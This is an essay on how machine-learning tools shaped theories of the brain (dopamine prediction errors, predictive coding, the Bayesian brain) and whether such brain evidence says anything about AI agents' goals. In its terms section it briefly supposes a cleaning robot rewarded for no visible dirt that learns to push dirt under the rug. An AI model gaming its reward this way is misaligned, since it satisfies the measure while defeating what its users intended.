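# Machine-learning theories of the brain and their use as evidence about AI agents

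## The theories, the borrowing and the question

Several leading theories of the brain use the same mathematics as machine learning, in which programs learn from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. One theory holds that the brain chemical dopamine signals how much better or worse a reward was than the animal expected. Another holds that the brain works by predicting its own sensory input, and a third holds that the mind weighs evidence by the laws of probability. Writers on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend or value, have since cited these theories as evidence about what goals AI systems will have and how those goals will form.

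*Human preferences as RL critic values*, an online essay on alignment, is a typical case. It proposes that the brain has a "critic", the machine-learning term for the part of a system that estimates how good a situation is. On this account, the critic's signal strengthens behaviour that led to something apparently new and good, and weakens it if the result seems new and bad. Mathematically, the signal is the change in predicted future reward, with distant rewards counting for less. Neuroscientists call the dopamine signal a reward prediction error. "They mean the same thing," the author writes, but acknowledges that most of the good experimental evidence comes from animals making short and easy predictions.

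The two mean the same thing for a historical reason. In the 1990s neuroscientists interpreted recordings from dopamine neurons using temporal difference learning, an algorithm that AI researchers had already developed. According to Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, some dopamine responses closely parallel the prediction errors that the algorithm computes, and this match strengthened the algorithm's standing as a framework for learning. A writer on alignment now cites the dopamine results to explain where preferences come from. The match was a real finding, because the neurons could have behaved otherwise, but it is harder to say how much it adds to our understanding of AI.

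### Terms

An agent is a system that forms some picture of its surroundings, has goals, and chooses actions based on both. A simple example is a robot vacuum cleaner that maps a flat and plans a route over the uncleaned floor. A model of agency is an account of how such a system forms beliefs, what its goals consist of, and how it gets from those beliefs and goals to an action.

Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, describe the alignment problem as ensuring that AI systems are "properly aligned with an appropriate set of values". If the cleaning robot is rewarded for leaving no visible dirt and learns to push the dirt under the rug, it is misaligned.

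In reinforcement learning, a system uses a numerical reward to learn which actions to take. For example, a program might start by pressing buttons at random in an Atari game and come to favour the presses that raise the score. In self-supervised learning, a system learns by predicting some parts of the data from other parts, without a reward or human labels. Language models get most of their initial training this way, by predicting the next word of a text from the words before it.

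Bayesian updating means revising a probability in the light of evidence by a fixed rule. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman devised a well-known example, which Gigerenzer (1991) discusses in *From Tools to Theories*. In a certain city 85 per cent of the cabs are Green and 15 per cent are Blue. A cab causes an accident at night, and a witness who identifies colours correctly 80 per cent of the time says that it was Blue. Picture 100 such accidents. The witness would correctly call 12 of the 15 Blue cabs Blue, and would wrongly call 17 of the 85 Green ones Blue. The chance that a cab really is Blue when the witness says so is therefore 12 out of 29:

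P(Blue | witness says Blue) = (0.15 × 0.80) / (0.15 × 0.80 + 0.85 × 0.20) ≈ 0.41

Most people say 80 per cent.

### Tools that became theories

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has written since the 1980s about an earlier round of borrowing. He argues that scientists who use a tool every day begin to think of their subject as working like the tool, which suggests new theories to them, and that a scientific community accepts such a theory more readily once its own members use the tool. He calls this the tools-to-theories heuristic. By tools he means the methods and instruments scientists use to evaluate theories, such as a statistical procedure or a clock. He offers the thesis as an account of one group of theories in cognitive psychology, the study of perception, memory and reasoning, and not of all science.

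His first case is inferential statistics, the methods researchers use to decide whether a result could be due to chance. The main techniques existed by the 1920s, but experimental psychologists took little interest in them before 1940. By 1955 more than 80 per cent of the experimental articles in leading journals used them, and Gigerenzer considers the tool standard from about that year.

In 1954 Wilson Tanner and John Swets proposed a new account of how people detect a faint sound or light. Psychologists since the early nineteenth century had assumed that people notice a stimulus only if it is strong enough to cross a threshold. In Tanner and Swets's theory, the mind instead decides whether a signal is present. It holds two probability distributions, one for noise alone and one for noise plus a signal. It computes how many times more likely the current sensation is under the second than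 under the first, and compares that ratio with a cut-off. The cut-off depends on how serious each possible mistake, a false alarm or a miss, would be. The statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson had already given researchers this procedure for choosing between two hypotheses. Tanner later called his model of the mind a "Neyman-Pearson" detector, and in unpublished flowcharts he drew a little statistician at work in the brain. New data had not prompted the theory. Tanner and Swets conceded that it seemed inconsistent with much of the existing data, and went on to criticise the form of the data.

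In 1967 Harold Kelley similarly proposed that people work out the causes of everyday events by unconsciously running an analysis of variance, a test that compares the variation between groups with the variation within them. By then about 70 per cent of experimental articles in psychology used that test.

Gigerenzer supports the claim about acceptance with cases of people who had the idea too early. In 1927 Louis Thurstone published a model of perceptual judgement that is formally equivalent to Tanner and Swets's, but neither he nor his followers interpreted it as the work of an inner statistician. In the early 1940s Egon Brunswik suggested that the perceptual system is an "intuitive statistician", and his colleagues rejected the idea. However, Brunswik's statistician calculated correlations, the tool of a rival camp in psychology. Ernest Hilgard, an experimentalist, called correlation "an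 instrument of the devil". Brunswik's case alone therefore doesn't show whether his colleagues rejected the idea because it came too early or because it relied on the wrong tool. Fritz Heider's case is more helpful. In 1958, when statistics were already standard, he proposed another of the rival camp's methods as a model of causal reasoning, and experimental psychologists ignored it until Kelley replaced that method with the analysis of variance. These are very few cases to base a thesis on, though they point in the same direction.

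The second tool is the digital computer. Herbert Simon, who worked on economics and psychology and helped found AI, learned to program the IBM 701 in the summer of 1954. Later that summer he began to think of both people and computers as systems that manipulate symbols. He and Allen Newell built the Logic Theorist, a program that proved theorems in logic. In 1958 they and a colleague presented it to psychologists as an account of how people solve problems.

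Most psychologists held back for most of two decades. In *Herbert Simon on mind as computer*, Gigerenzer and Goldstein attribute much of the delay to the computers themselves. At Harvard's Center for Cognitive Studies, which a supporter of the new psychology had helped found, the computer ran for 83 hours in an average week of 1965–66, and 56 of those hours went on debugging and maintenance. They say acceptance came when personal computers reached laboratories in the late 1970s. The dates don't quite fit, since Simon estimated that the number of researchers in the field at Carnegie Mellon, his university, doubled or tripled between about 1973 and 1979, and Apple sold its first machine only in 1976.

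Simon read this history of his discovery in manuscript and disputed part of it. He welcomed the attention to tools ("right on!") but found the case "a bit too one-sided". He pointed out that engineers and mathematicians also had computers but did not see them as models of human thought. Those who did, he said, were already trying to describe human decision-makers as information processors, in studies of organisations and of an Air Force early warning station. The idea suggested a use for the computer, which in turn made the idea workable, a relationship he called "chicken and egg". He also rejected the word "metaphor", because he considered a program that simulates thinking to be a theory in the same sense as a set of differential equations in physics.

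Simon's objection limits the thesis without overturning it, because a tool may be necessary for a theory and still produce no theory for someone who is not looking for one. But Simon himself drew a hypothesis about people from the hardware of the day when he wrote in 1979 that, since computers carry out their processes one after another, it was "natural to hypothesize the same seriality in human beings".

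Gigerenzer compares a borrowed tool to a Trojan horse, because the habits of using it enter the theory along with its mathematics. Nineteenth-century astronomers trusted their theories and used significance tests to throw out suspect observations, whereas twentieth-century psychologists trusted their data and used similar tests to throw out hypotheses. If Kelley had modelled the mind on the astronomers, his theory would have described people as doubting their observations first.

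The cab problem contains a hidden assumption of the same kind. Tversky and Kahneman took 41 per cent as the correct answer and counted the usual reply of 80 per cent as an error of reasoning. They got 41 per cent by applying Bayes' rule to the two companies' shares of the city's cabs, but someone who starts from even odds between the companies gets 80 per cent from the same rule. With Neyman and Pearson's methods, the answer can range from 28 to 82 per cent, depending on what one assumes about the witness. Psychologists had learned statistics from textbooks that presented a single method as the correct one, and some of them carried that belief into their research on how people reason. Gigerenzer (2020), in *How to Explain Behavior?*, still counts the tools-to-theories heuristic as a source of useful and novel theories, and advises researchers to "take a close look at the assumptions the tool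 transfers to the mind".

### When the tool also shapes the data

Testing may not expose a bad assumption, because the tool that inspired a theory can also determine which data researchers collect to test it. Gigerenzer and the philosopher Thomas Sturm made this argument in a 2007 chapter, *Tools = theories = data?*, which they later published in Spanish as *¿Herramientas=teorías=datos?* (2011).

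Before Tanner and Swets, experimenters did not generally record false alarms and misses separately. Afterwards they designed experiments to produce both, because the theory needs both, and used the results to judge the theory. Kelley's followers told their subjects how often various events had occurred, because an analysis of variance requires repeated observations. Earlier researchers on causal perception had shown people moving dots and had not used frequencies. Gigerenzer and Sturm describe a circle in which tools inspire theories and produce the data that support them, so that tools, theories and data may each end up being used to justify the others. They say they know of no general procedure for avoiding this, though they do not claim that it always happens or is unavoidable. They think the best course is to study past cases and make scientists aware of the danger.

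This kind of circularity does not necessarily make a theory untestable. If researchers count false alarms and misses because of a theory, the results can still contradict that theory. But the experiment is much less likely to produce evidence for a rival theory that does not use those categories.

The standard objection is that the origin of an idea has no bearing on its truth. August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream, and chemists do not count that as evidence against the structure. The philosophers Hans Reichenbach and Karl Popper made this a general principle by separating the discovery of a theory from its justification and leaving the study of discovery to psychologists. Gigerenzer and Sturm agree only in part. The fact that a theory came from a tool does not show whether it is right or wrong. But a metaphor highlights some features of a thing and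 obscures others, and a critic who knows where the metaphor came from has a better idea of where to look for what it left out.

David Papineau, also a philosopher, put the objection more carefully. He argued that psychologists may have needed good experimental support as well as familiarity with statistics before they would accept these theories. Gigerenzer and Sturm think this is too simple, because some of the support became possible only once researchers had assumed the theory was correct. Some findings also depend heavily on how experimenters frame the question. People seem overconfident when asked for the probability of a single event, but much or all of the effect disappears when they are asked about frequencies instead.

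Gigerenzer and Sturm use the case for atoms as their model of better support for a theory. In the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, researchers found independently that substances combine in fixed numerical proportions, that solids have structures which rule out continuous matter, and that one can calculate the number of particles in a sample. Such different findings would be unlikely to agree unless atoms were real. Gigerenzer and Sturm leave open whether theories of the mind as statistician or computer have comparable support. Nickles (2019), in *The crowbar model of method and its implications*, is less hopeful about theories derived from scientists' tools. He sees a long-run trade-off in science between fast innovation and confidence that the resulting theories describe reality. He regards the tools-to-theories heuristic as an instance of that trade-off, although some of its supporters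 had hoped it would offer a way to avoid it.

### Words that travel both ways

Gigerenzer's cases all involve researchers turning their own tools into theories of the mind, but AI and brain science borrow from each other. Floridi and Nobre (2024) argue in *Anthropomorphising Machines and Computerising Minds* that this borrowing has left both fields with a misleading vocabulary. Researchers in a young science need names for new things and take them from neighbouring fields. AI researchers took "learning", "memory", "neuron", "attention" and "hallucination" from the study of people and animals. John McCarthy recalled coining "artificial intelligence" while trying "to get money for a summer study". Brain scientists took "coding", "channel", "signal-to-noise ratio" and "information processing" from engineers and computer scientists.

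Floridi and Nobre's clearest example is "attention". In psychology it covers the ways the brain prioritizes signals that matter for what a person or animal is doing. In a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, it is a calculation that sets how much weight each word in a passage gets when the network processes another word. They consider the resemblance superficial. The idea of an agent has a similar history. AI programmers have long used a design called belief-desire-intention, in which a program's model of the world is called belief, its goals desire and its choices intention. Someone who later reports that such a program has beliefs and desires may only be repeating the names its programmers gave to its parts.

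Floridi and Nobre also criticise neuroscientists who find a brain area whose activity tracks some variable in a reinforcement learning or Bayesian model, and then write "as if the brain were really running these computational functions mathematically". They examine no particular study of this sort, so their remark is a caution and does not refute the findings. Neuroscience and machine learning mean different things by "attention", but in the case of dopamine they share an equation, from which researchers can derive predictions that recordings from neurons might contradict. This makes the borrowing far more useful than a shared word, but it also makes it harder to count a match between brain and machine as two discoveries.

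### The question

Even within a single research programme, a description of an idea can omit its origin. Shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed in 2022, holds that human values are learned influences on decisions, each active in situations like those in which a reward first strengthened it. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a notice from an AI safety research centre where Turner worked, describes the theory as starting from "neuroscientifically grounded theories like predictive processing and reinforcement learning". *Shard Theory*, an overview from within the programme, describes the work as "simply applying the modern ML [machine learning] lens to the question of value learning" and extends its predictions to both humans and AI systems. Both descriptions are fair, but a reader who saw only the first could easily mistake the theory for an independent finding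 from neuroscience.

Some people in the field have noticed the difficulty. *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system* (2018), by Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind, proposed that dopamine trains the front part of the brain until the activity there amounts to a second, separate learning algorithm. DeepMind's *Prefrontal cortex meta reinforcement learning system* describes the framework they used as one "developed in AI research". The paper was later discussed on the Alignment Forum, a site for alignment research, under the heading *Matt Botvinick on the spontaneous emergence of learning*, which names one of its authors. One commenter called the paper "~zero evidence" that trained AI systems will contain search algorithms of their own, arguing that anyone who had worked out the best way to act on the available information would have predicted the result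 beforehand.

Evidence about brains can also be irrelevant to AI because the two are too different. In the alignment researcher Steven Byrnes's detailed model of the brain, a mostly hardwired part, centred on the hypothalamus and brainstem, supplies the signals that train a part that learns from experience. He expects future AI to have a similar design. But according to a sympathetic Asterisk account of his work, if large language models turn out to need no such design, his model "doesn't have much to tell us about AI safety". Where brains and machines do closely resemble each other, researchers may have built in the resemblance when they chose their equations. So when can evidence about brains teach us something about AI that machine-learning researchers had not already assumed?

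## Prediction: from data compression to theories of the brain, 1955 to 2013

Predictive coding, the theory that parts of the brain pass on only what other parts failed to predict, takes its name from a data compression method that the engineer Peter Elias developed in his doctoral thesis at Harvard. Elias started looking for a topic in 1948, just as Claude Shannon founded information theory, and used prediction results by Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, to study how few bits a signal needs. Gallager (2008), in *Peter Elias*, a memoir of his former supervisor, calls the underlying idea "simplicity itself". Whatever a receiver could have predicted from earlier symbols carries no new information, so the sender needs to encode only the error in the prediction.

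In *Predictive coding--I*, Elias (1955) described a procedure in which the transmitter and the receiver both store the past values of a signal and use them to estimate the next one. The transmitter sends the difference between the true value and the estimate, and the receiver adds that difference to its own estimate. Suppose the signal so far is 10, 12, 14 and both ends continue the trend to estimate 16. If the next value is 17, the transmitter sends 1. A good predictor makes mostly small errors, which take fewer bits to send. Engineers still use the technique in speech analysis, as Friston and Parr (2026) note in *The phantastic organ*, a history of predictive theories of the brain.

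Elias was writing about telecommunications, and he disliked loose borrowing from his field. In a 1958 editorial, he mocked it by describing an imaginary paper called "Information Theory, Photosynthesis, and Religion".

### From the retina to the cortex

Mandyam Srinivasan, Simon Laughlin and Andreas Dubs applied predictive coding to the eye in 1982. Early sensory systems must send information from many receptors through far fewer outgoing neurons, which Druckmann, Hu and Chklovskii describe as a communication bottleneck. Neighbouring points in a scene usually have similar brightness, so the receptors around a point can predict its brightness fairly well. Srinivasan and his colleagues proposed that inhibitory connections subtract this prediction, so the cell signals the difference.

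Physiologists already knew that many retinal cells respond to light at the centre of a small region and that light around the centre suppresses the response. The new theory gave a reason for this pattern and predicted how it should change in dim light. Each receptor's signal is then noisier, so a good predictor should average over a wider area and subtract less, and the inhibition should become weaker and more spread out. An engineer's tool had suggested the theory, but the tool did not guarantee that neurons would change in this way. Srinivasan and his colleagues found the change in neurons of the fly's eye.

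The mathematician David Mumford extended the scheme to the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. Cortical areas form a rough hierarchy, from areas that handle simple features such as edges to areas that handle whole objects, and most of the connections between them run in both directions. In *On the Computational Architecture of the Neocortex II*, Mumford (1992) proposed that a higher area sends down a template, its best reconstruction of the lower area's signals, and that the lower area sends back the features the template failed to predict. He suggested that pyramidal cells deep in the cortex send the templates and pyramidal cells near its surface send the unpredicted features. All the areas would exchange these messages at the same time.

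### Rao and Ballard's network

In 1999 Rajesh Rao and Dana Ballard turned this kind of proposal into a working computer model of vision. Their network has the image at the bottom and two levels of model neurons above it. It works as follows:

1. A group of 32 neurons at level 1 handles one patch of the image, 16 pixels by 16. Each neuron stands for a pattern of light and dark. Adding up the patterns, each in proportion to its neuron's activity, gives a predicted patch.
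2. The network subtracts the predicted patch from the real one and uses the error to correct the activities.
3. Level 2, with 128 neurons, covers three overlapping patches and predicts the activities at level 1. Separate error neurons compute the difference between those activities and the prediction, and send it up to level 2, which corrects its own activities.
4. These corrections run together until the activities settle. The network then changes the patterns slightly, so that it will predict similar images better in future.

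In the simplest version, leaving out a term that keeps the activities small, the correction at level 1 is:

change in r ∝ Uᵀ(I − Ur) / σ² + (r_td − r) / σ_td²

Here I is the image patch, r is the list of activities, U is the set of stored patterns (so Ur is the predicted patch), and r_td is the activity that level 2 predicts. The first term pulls the activities towards values whose predicted patch matches the image, and the second pulls them towards level 2's prediction. The variances σ² and σ_td² measure how noisy each source is, and the noisier source has less influence.

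Rao and Ballard trained the network on several thousand patches from five natural images. The patterns at level 1 came to resemble edges and bars, much like the stimuli that drive many cells in the primary visual cortex, the first cortical area to receive signals from the eyes. Rao and Ballard then tested the network on a puzzle from the 1960s. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel had found neurons in the visual cortex of cats and monkeys that fire strongly at a short line but weakly, or not at all, when the same line extends beyond the region the cell usually responds to. This behaviour, called endstopping, is odd for a cell that is supposed to detect lines.

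A cell's weaker response to a long bar than to a short one makes sense if the cell is signalling a prediction error. In natural scenes, a short stretch of edge is usually part of a longer one, so level 2 of the model learns to predict long lines. A long bar fits the prediction and leaves little error, while a short bar on its own leaves a lot. Of the 32 error neurons in the central group, 28 lost more than half their peak response when the bar was long. When Rao and Ballard disconnected the feedback from level 2, only five did.

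Rao and Ballard had not fitted the network to recordings from neurons. Its responses to bars of different lengths followed from the statistics of the images, which makes the resemblance to real cells more impressive. But they acknowledged that inhibition between neighbouring neurons in the same area might also produce such effects, and showed that their equations could be rewritten so that these connections did part of the computation. Endstopping is therefore better evidence that neurons respond to departures from context than that the predictions come from a higher area. To support the claim about higher areas, they cited experiments on anaesthetised monkeys in which shutting down higher visual areas reduced this suppression in lower ones. More direct tests came after 2020. Rao and Ballard also suggested that the dopamine signal might be another case of predictive coding.

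### Helmholtz and free energy

The idea that perception consists of informed guesses about the world is much older than Elias's method. In the 1860s the German physicist and physiologist Hermann von Helmholtz argued that the image on the retina is ambiguous, since a small object nearby can produce the same image as a large one far away. He argued that people resolve this ambiguity through what he called unconscious inference, seeing whatever objects would normally have produced the current activity in their nerves. If you press the outer corner of your closed eye, a patch of light appears on the side nearest the nose, because light from that side normally stimulates that part of the retina.

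Helmholtz also thought that action plays a part in perception. In a passage quoted in *The Radically Embodied Conscious Cybernetic Bayesian Brain*, he compares each movement that changes the appearance of objects to "an experiment" by which we test whether we have understood how the objects are arranged. Twentieth-century psychologists continued to use the idea. In 1967, for example, Ulric Neisser described perception as adapting an internal model until it matches the input.

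Helmholtz held that people use past experience to interpret ambiguous images long before machine learning existed, so a critic cannot dismiss evidence for his theory as circular. However, he did not explain how a network of neurons could carry out the inference. Later theories took their explanations largely from statistics, physics and machine learning.

One of those answers involves another idea named after Helmholtz, the Helmholtz free energy. A system's free energy is its average energy minus its temperature times its entropy, which measures how widely the system spreads over its possible states. At a fixed temperature, a system settles into the spread with the lowest free energy. Physicists often cannot calculate that minimum directly. In 1955, Richard Feynman published a method for such cases. It replaces the hard calculation with a simpler one that gives a bound, then adjusts the simpler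 one to make the bound as tight as possible. Methods of this type are called variational.

Hinton and Zemel, in *Autoencoders, Minimum Description Length and Helmholtz Free Energy*, brought free energy into the study of neural networks in the early 1990s through data compression. They imagined a sender who describes an image with a short code and then transmits the corrections needed to rebuild it exactly. They called the total number of bits the "energy" of the code, which is unrelated to the energy that a brain or a computer uses. If two codes are equally good, the sender can use the choice between them to convey one bit of some other message, and so gets one bit back. The net number of bits is therefore the average energy of the codes minus the entropy of the choice, which has the same form as Helmholtz's free energy.

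In 1995 Peter Dayan, Geoffrey Hinton and two colleagues used this result in a neural network they named the Helmholtz machine. Its recognition connections run upwards and turn an input into a description of its causes, and its generative connections run downwards and turn a description into an input. Both sets must be trained without being given the correct descriptions. Hinton, Dayan and colleagues (1995) solved this problem in *The wake-sleep algorithm for unsupervised neural networks* by using each set to train the other. In the "wake" phase, the recognition connections process real data, and the generative connections learn to reconstruct the activity at each layer from the layer above. In the "sleep" phase, the generative connections produce made-up data whose causes are known, and the recognition connections learn to recover those causes.

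Friston and Parr think the Helmholtz machine was probably not a form of predictive coding. A trained Helmholtz machine goes from an image to a description in one upward pass, whereas Rao and Ballard's network works out a new answer for each image by reducing errors. The Helmholtz machine's main contribution to brain theory was its measure of success.

### Why lowering free energy approximates Bayes' rule

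Let o be an observation and s the hidden state of the world that caused it. A model assigns a probability p(o,s) to each combination of the two. Let q(s) be the current guess, a probability for each possible state. The variational free energy is

F = E_q[ln q(s) − ln p(o,s)]

where E_q means the average over states, weighted by the guess. Because p(o,s) equals p(s|o) times p(o), the same quantity splits into two parts:

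F = E_q[ln q(s) − ln p(s|o)] − ln p(o)

The first part, called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the guess is from p(s|o), the answer that Bayes' rule gives. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the guess and the exact answer are the same. The second part, −ln p(o), is the surprise, which is larger when the observation is less probable under the model. The surprise does not depend on the guess, so if the model stays the same and a change in the guess lowers F, the guess must have moved closer to the Bayesian answer by the same amount. This helps because finding p(s|o) directly may require adding up the probabilities of an enormous number of possible states, but one can choose a simple kind of guess for which F is easy to calculate.

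F can be calculated by hand for the cab problem. The model gives a probability of 0.12 that the cab is Blue and the witness calls it Blue, and 0.17 that the cab is Green and the witness calls it Blue. For someone who is 80 per cent sure that the cab was Blue, F is about 1.55. At 50 per cent it is about 1.25. F is lowest, at about 1.24, when the person is 41 per cent sure, which is the answer from Bayes' rule. This minimum equals the surprise, −ln(0.12 + 0.17).

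*A theory of cortical responses* (Friston, 2005) made free energy the basis of a general theory of the cortex. (Friston gives it the opposite sign and maximises it, which is equivalent.) In this theory the brain lowers free energy quickly by changing the activity of its neurons, which is perception, and slowly by changing the strength of its connections, which is learning. If all the uncertainties follow bell curves, lowering free energy amounts to reducing prediction errors, with each error weighted by its reliability. *A tutorial on the free-energy framework for modelling perception and learning* (Bogacz, 2017) accordingly presents Friston's framework as an extension of Rao and Ballard's model. *Information and Efficiency in the Nervous System*, a 2013 synthesis, acknowledges the machine-learning ancestry, tracing the use of free energy in theories of neural computation to Hinton and to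 Douglas Hofstadter.

Friston's paper also fits Gigerenzer's account of tools that become theories. Friston had earlier devised a statistical method that became standard for analysing brain scans. In the paper, he called the question of where the brain gets its prior expectations "a solved problem in statistics". The solution, empirical Bayes, estimates the expectations from the data, with each level of a hierarchy supplying them to the level below. Friston proposed that the cortex does the same.

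Friston supported the theory with a wide range of findings. Connections in the cortex run both ways, and in the brain's visual relay station, those returning from the cortex outnumber those going forward by about ten to one. When an odd tone interrupts a run of identical ones, electrodes on the scalp pick up an extra response, which Friston interprets as a prediction error. Scientists knew most of these facts before he proposed the theory, so the findings, though attractive in their breadth, were a less severe test than the dim-light prediction was for the theory of the retina. Friston later expanded the theory into the free energy principle, which he applies to anything that persists, including all agents. In 2013 the philosopher Andy Clark brought the wider programme to many psychologists and philosophers. By then it covered perception, learning and action, and it is now usually called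 predictive processing.

### The Bayesian brain

The Bayesian brain hypothesis holds that the brain represents how uncertain it is and updates its beliefs roughly by Bayes' rule. It attracted growing attention around the turn of the century. A small example shows how it relates to predictive coding. Someone believes that a room is at about 20 degrees, with a variance of 4. A thermometer whose readings have a variance of 2 shows 26. If both uncertainties follow bell curves, Bayes' rule gives:

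prediction error = 26 − 20 = 6

weight = 4 / (4 + 2) = 2/3

new estimate = 20 + 2/3 × 6 = 24

new variance = 1 / (1/4 + 1/2) ≈ 1.33

The new estimate is the old one plus two thirds of the prediction error. The thermometer reading gets more weight than the prior belief because it is twice as precise. The new estimate has a smaller variance than either source because it combines information from both. Engineers call the two-thirds weight the Kalman gain, after the Kalman filter, a method for tracking moving objects.

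A network can reach 24 without using the formula. Let x be its current estimate. The thermometer pulls x upwards with a force of (26 − x)/2, and the prior belief pulls it with a force of (20 − x)/4. When x is 20, the forces are 3 and 0, so x rises. When x is 24, they are 1 and −1, so x stops changing. These are the two terms in Rao and Ballard's equation, reduced to single numbers.

But a brain could also reach 24 by taking a weighted average of 20 and 26, with no neuron that signals an error. An answer of 24 is consistent with Bayes' rule whether or not predictive coding produced it. Evidence for the Bayesian brain is often about what people conclude, and finding out how they reach those conclusions requires recordings from neurons.

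Marc Ernst and Martin Banks carried out one of the best-known behavioural tests in 2002. People judged which of two raised bars was taller, with a standard height of 55 millimetres. They saw the bars as three-dimensional patterns of dots and felt them through devices that pushed back against the thumb and forefinger. Ernst and Banks first measured each sense alone. The smallest difference people could reliably detect by touch was about 8.5 per cent. By sight, it was about 4 per cent when the picture was clear and about 20 per cent when the dots were noisiest.

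Each sense's reliability determines how much weight it should get when people use both. Variance is proportional to the square of these thresholds, so sight should carry roughly 80 per cent of the weight with the clear picture and about 15 per cent with the noisiest one. Ernst and Banks then gave people bars whose seen and felt heights differed by a few millimetres. As the picture got worse, people's judgements shifted from sight towards touch, closely following the predicted weights. People were also more precise with both senses than with either alone, by about the amount the rule predicts. Ernst and Banks had calculated these predictions from the single-sense tests, without fitting any parameters to the combined results.

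### Can a Bayesian model fail?

Bayesian cognitive science applies the same approach to reasoning, language and concept learning, where the quantities in the model are much harder to measure. A modeller has to decide which hypotheses a person considers, how probable the person finds each one before seeing the evidence, and how the person thinks the evidence arises. Some models also need an assumption about how bad different mistakes are. A modeller with enough freedom in these choices can make almost any behaviour look like the right answer to some problem.

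Matt Jones and Bradley Love made this objection in 2011, arguing that Bayes' rule only combines numbers and that most of a model's explanation comes from the assumptions put into it. They were especially critical of work that describes an ideal solution without measuring people's surroundings or asking what mental process produces the behaviour. They compared such work to behaviourism, the school of psychology that refused to discuss what goes on inside the mind. They wanted Bayesian modellers to address questions of mechanism, but did not ask them to give up Bayesian models.

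Jeffrey Bowers and Colin Davis went further in 2012 and called many of the models "just-so stories". They complained that researchers chose priors after seeing the data and seldom checked whether a non-Bayesian model would do as well. Research on motion perception illustrates the problem. Faint moving patterns tend to look slower than bold ones, and an influential Bayesian model explains this by assuming that people expect things to move slowly and rely more on that expectation when the evidence is weak. But at high speeds faint patterns can look faster. A modeller can accommodate either result by changing the assumed prior or noise, so neither refutes the theory that the brain is Bayesian.

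Thomas Griffiths and three colleagues replied in the same year that the critics had confused a framework with the models built in it. They argued that a particular model makes predictions that can be wrong, but no single experiment can refute the Bayesian framework, just as none can refute the idea of modelling the mind with neural networks. They also denied that they aimed to show people reason optimally, and said they use the ideal solution to discover what assumptions people bring to a problem. Bowers and Davis answered that Bayesian researchers had often described human performance as optimal or close to it.

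Griffiths and his colleagues are right that one can test a framework only through its models. But their defence also means that a long list of successful Bayesian models is weak evidence that the mind is Bayesian if the modellers could choose their assumptions freely each time. The evidence is much stronger when independent evidence fixes the assumptions, as the single-sense tests did for Ernst and Banks.

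A simpler process may still explain answers that match Bayes' rule. In 2006 Griffiths and Joshua Tenenbaum asked people to predict everyday quantities, such as the total baking time of a cake that had already been in the oven for a given time. The typical answers came close to those Bayes' rule gives with prior probabilities taken from real-world records. Two years later Michael Mozer, Harold Pashler and Hadjar Homaei showed that a crowd would give the same typical answers if each person remembered only two cases. The spread of individual answers fitted this explanation better than the idea that each person knows the full distribution.

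## Reward: from animal learning to algorithms and back to dopamine, 1972 to 2013

Reinforcement learning began in psychology, with experiments on animals, whereas predictive coding started as an engineer's method and became a theory of the brain decades later. In the 1890s Edward Thorndike shut hungry cats in "puzzle boxes" with food in view outside. To open one of the boxes, a cat had to press a platform, pull a string and push a bar. The cats clawed and bit at everything until they happened on the right actions. Over repeated trials, their escape time could fall from 300 seconds to 6 or 7. Thorndike concluded that pleasure "stamps in" the actions that lead to it, while other actions fade. He called this the Law of Effect.

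Ivan Pavlov studied learning in which the outcome does not depend on what the animal does. A dog that regularly hears a metronome before it gets food begins to salivate at the sound. Psychologists call this classical conditioning, and the mathematics of reward prediction grew out of attempts to explain it.

### Blocking and the Rescorla–Wagner rule

In the late 1960s Leon Kamin showed that an animal may not learn to connect a signal with an outcome even if the two repeatedly occur close together. Psychologists had assumed that it would. Kamin trained rats to expect an outcome after one signal, then added a second signal and followed the pair with the same outcome. When he later presented the second signal alone, the rats hardly responded to it. Rats that had skipped the first stage readily learned to respond to the second signal.

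If a light always comes before food and an experimenter adds a sound, the rat learns little about the sound because the light already predicts the food. This effect is called blocking. Dudhabhate and Costa (2026), in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, write that its discovery established that animals learn when their predictions are wrong.

Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner put this into an equation in 1972, mainly to account for blocking. For a light and a sound presented together, the rule for the sound is:

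change in V_sound = learning rate × [R − (V_light + V_sound)]

V_light and V_sound measure how strongly each signal predicts the outcome, and R is the most that the outcome can support. The term in brackets is the prediction error. Suppose R is 1 and the rat has already learned about the light, so V_light is 1. When the sound is added, the error is 1 − (1 + 0) = 0, and the rat learns nothing about the sound. If both signals are new and equally noticeable, each V ends up at 0.5.

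The engineers Bernard Widrow and Marcian Hoff had already published this rule in 1960 as a way to adjust the weights in a device that learns from examples. Sutton and Barto (2018), in the standard textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, call the two rules "essentially the same". The Bayesian update in the thermometer example also has this form. The agreement between psychologists and engineers is weak evidence about the brain, because almost any method that improves a forecast a little at a time will move it by some part of its latest error.

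The Rescorla–Wagner rule treats a whole trial as a single step, so it cannot represent when things happen within the trial. It also cannot explain second-order conditioning. For example, once a dog salivated to a metronome, Pavlov could train it to salivate to a black square by showing the square before the metronome, even though no food followed.

### Temporal difference learning

Richard Sutton studied psychology at Stanford in the 1970s and read whatever he could find there on machine learning. Most of it was about learning from examples, but he knew that animals "do things to get rewards", he told *Communications of the ACM* for its article *A Rewarding Line of Work*. The exception was the work of Harry Klopf, a US Air Force scientist who believed that individual neurons seek rewards. Sutton wrote to Klopf, and in 1978 he joined Andrew Barto at the University of Massachusetts on a project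 to test Klopf's ideas.

In 1950, Alan Turing proposed machines that learn from reward, and later that decade Arthur Samuel wrote a draughts program that improved by playing against itself. By the 1970s, however, most AI researchers had moved on to other methods.

Sutton and Barto wanted a system that could predict all the reward still to come. Temporal difference (TD) learning checks each prediction by comparing it with the next one, so the learner does not have to wait until every reward has arrived and remember everything that led up to it.

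Let V(now) be the total future reward that the learner expects from its present situation. Later rewards count for less, by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 for each step of delay. If the predictions are right, V(now) should on average equal the reward r that arrives on the next step plus the discounted value of the situation that follows. The TD error is the difference:

δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

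The learner then corrects its earlier prediction by a fraction of the error:

new V(now) = V(now) + learning rate × δ

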